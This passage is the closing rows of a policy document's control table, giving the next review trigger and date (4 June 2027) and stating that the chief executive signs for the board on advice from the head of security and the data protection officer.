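| Next review | Any change on the review list, or 4 June 2027 at the latest |
| Signed | Chief executive, for the board, with written advice from the head of security and the data protection officer |
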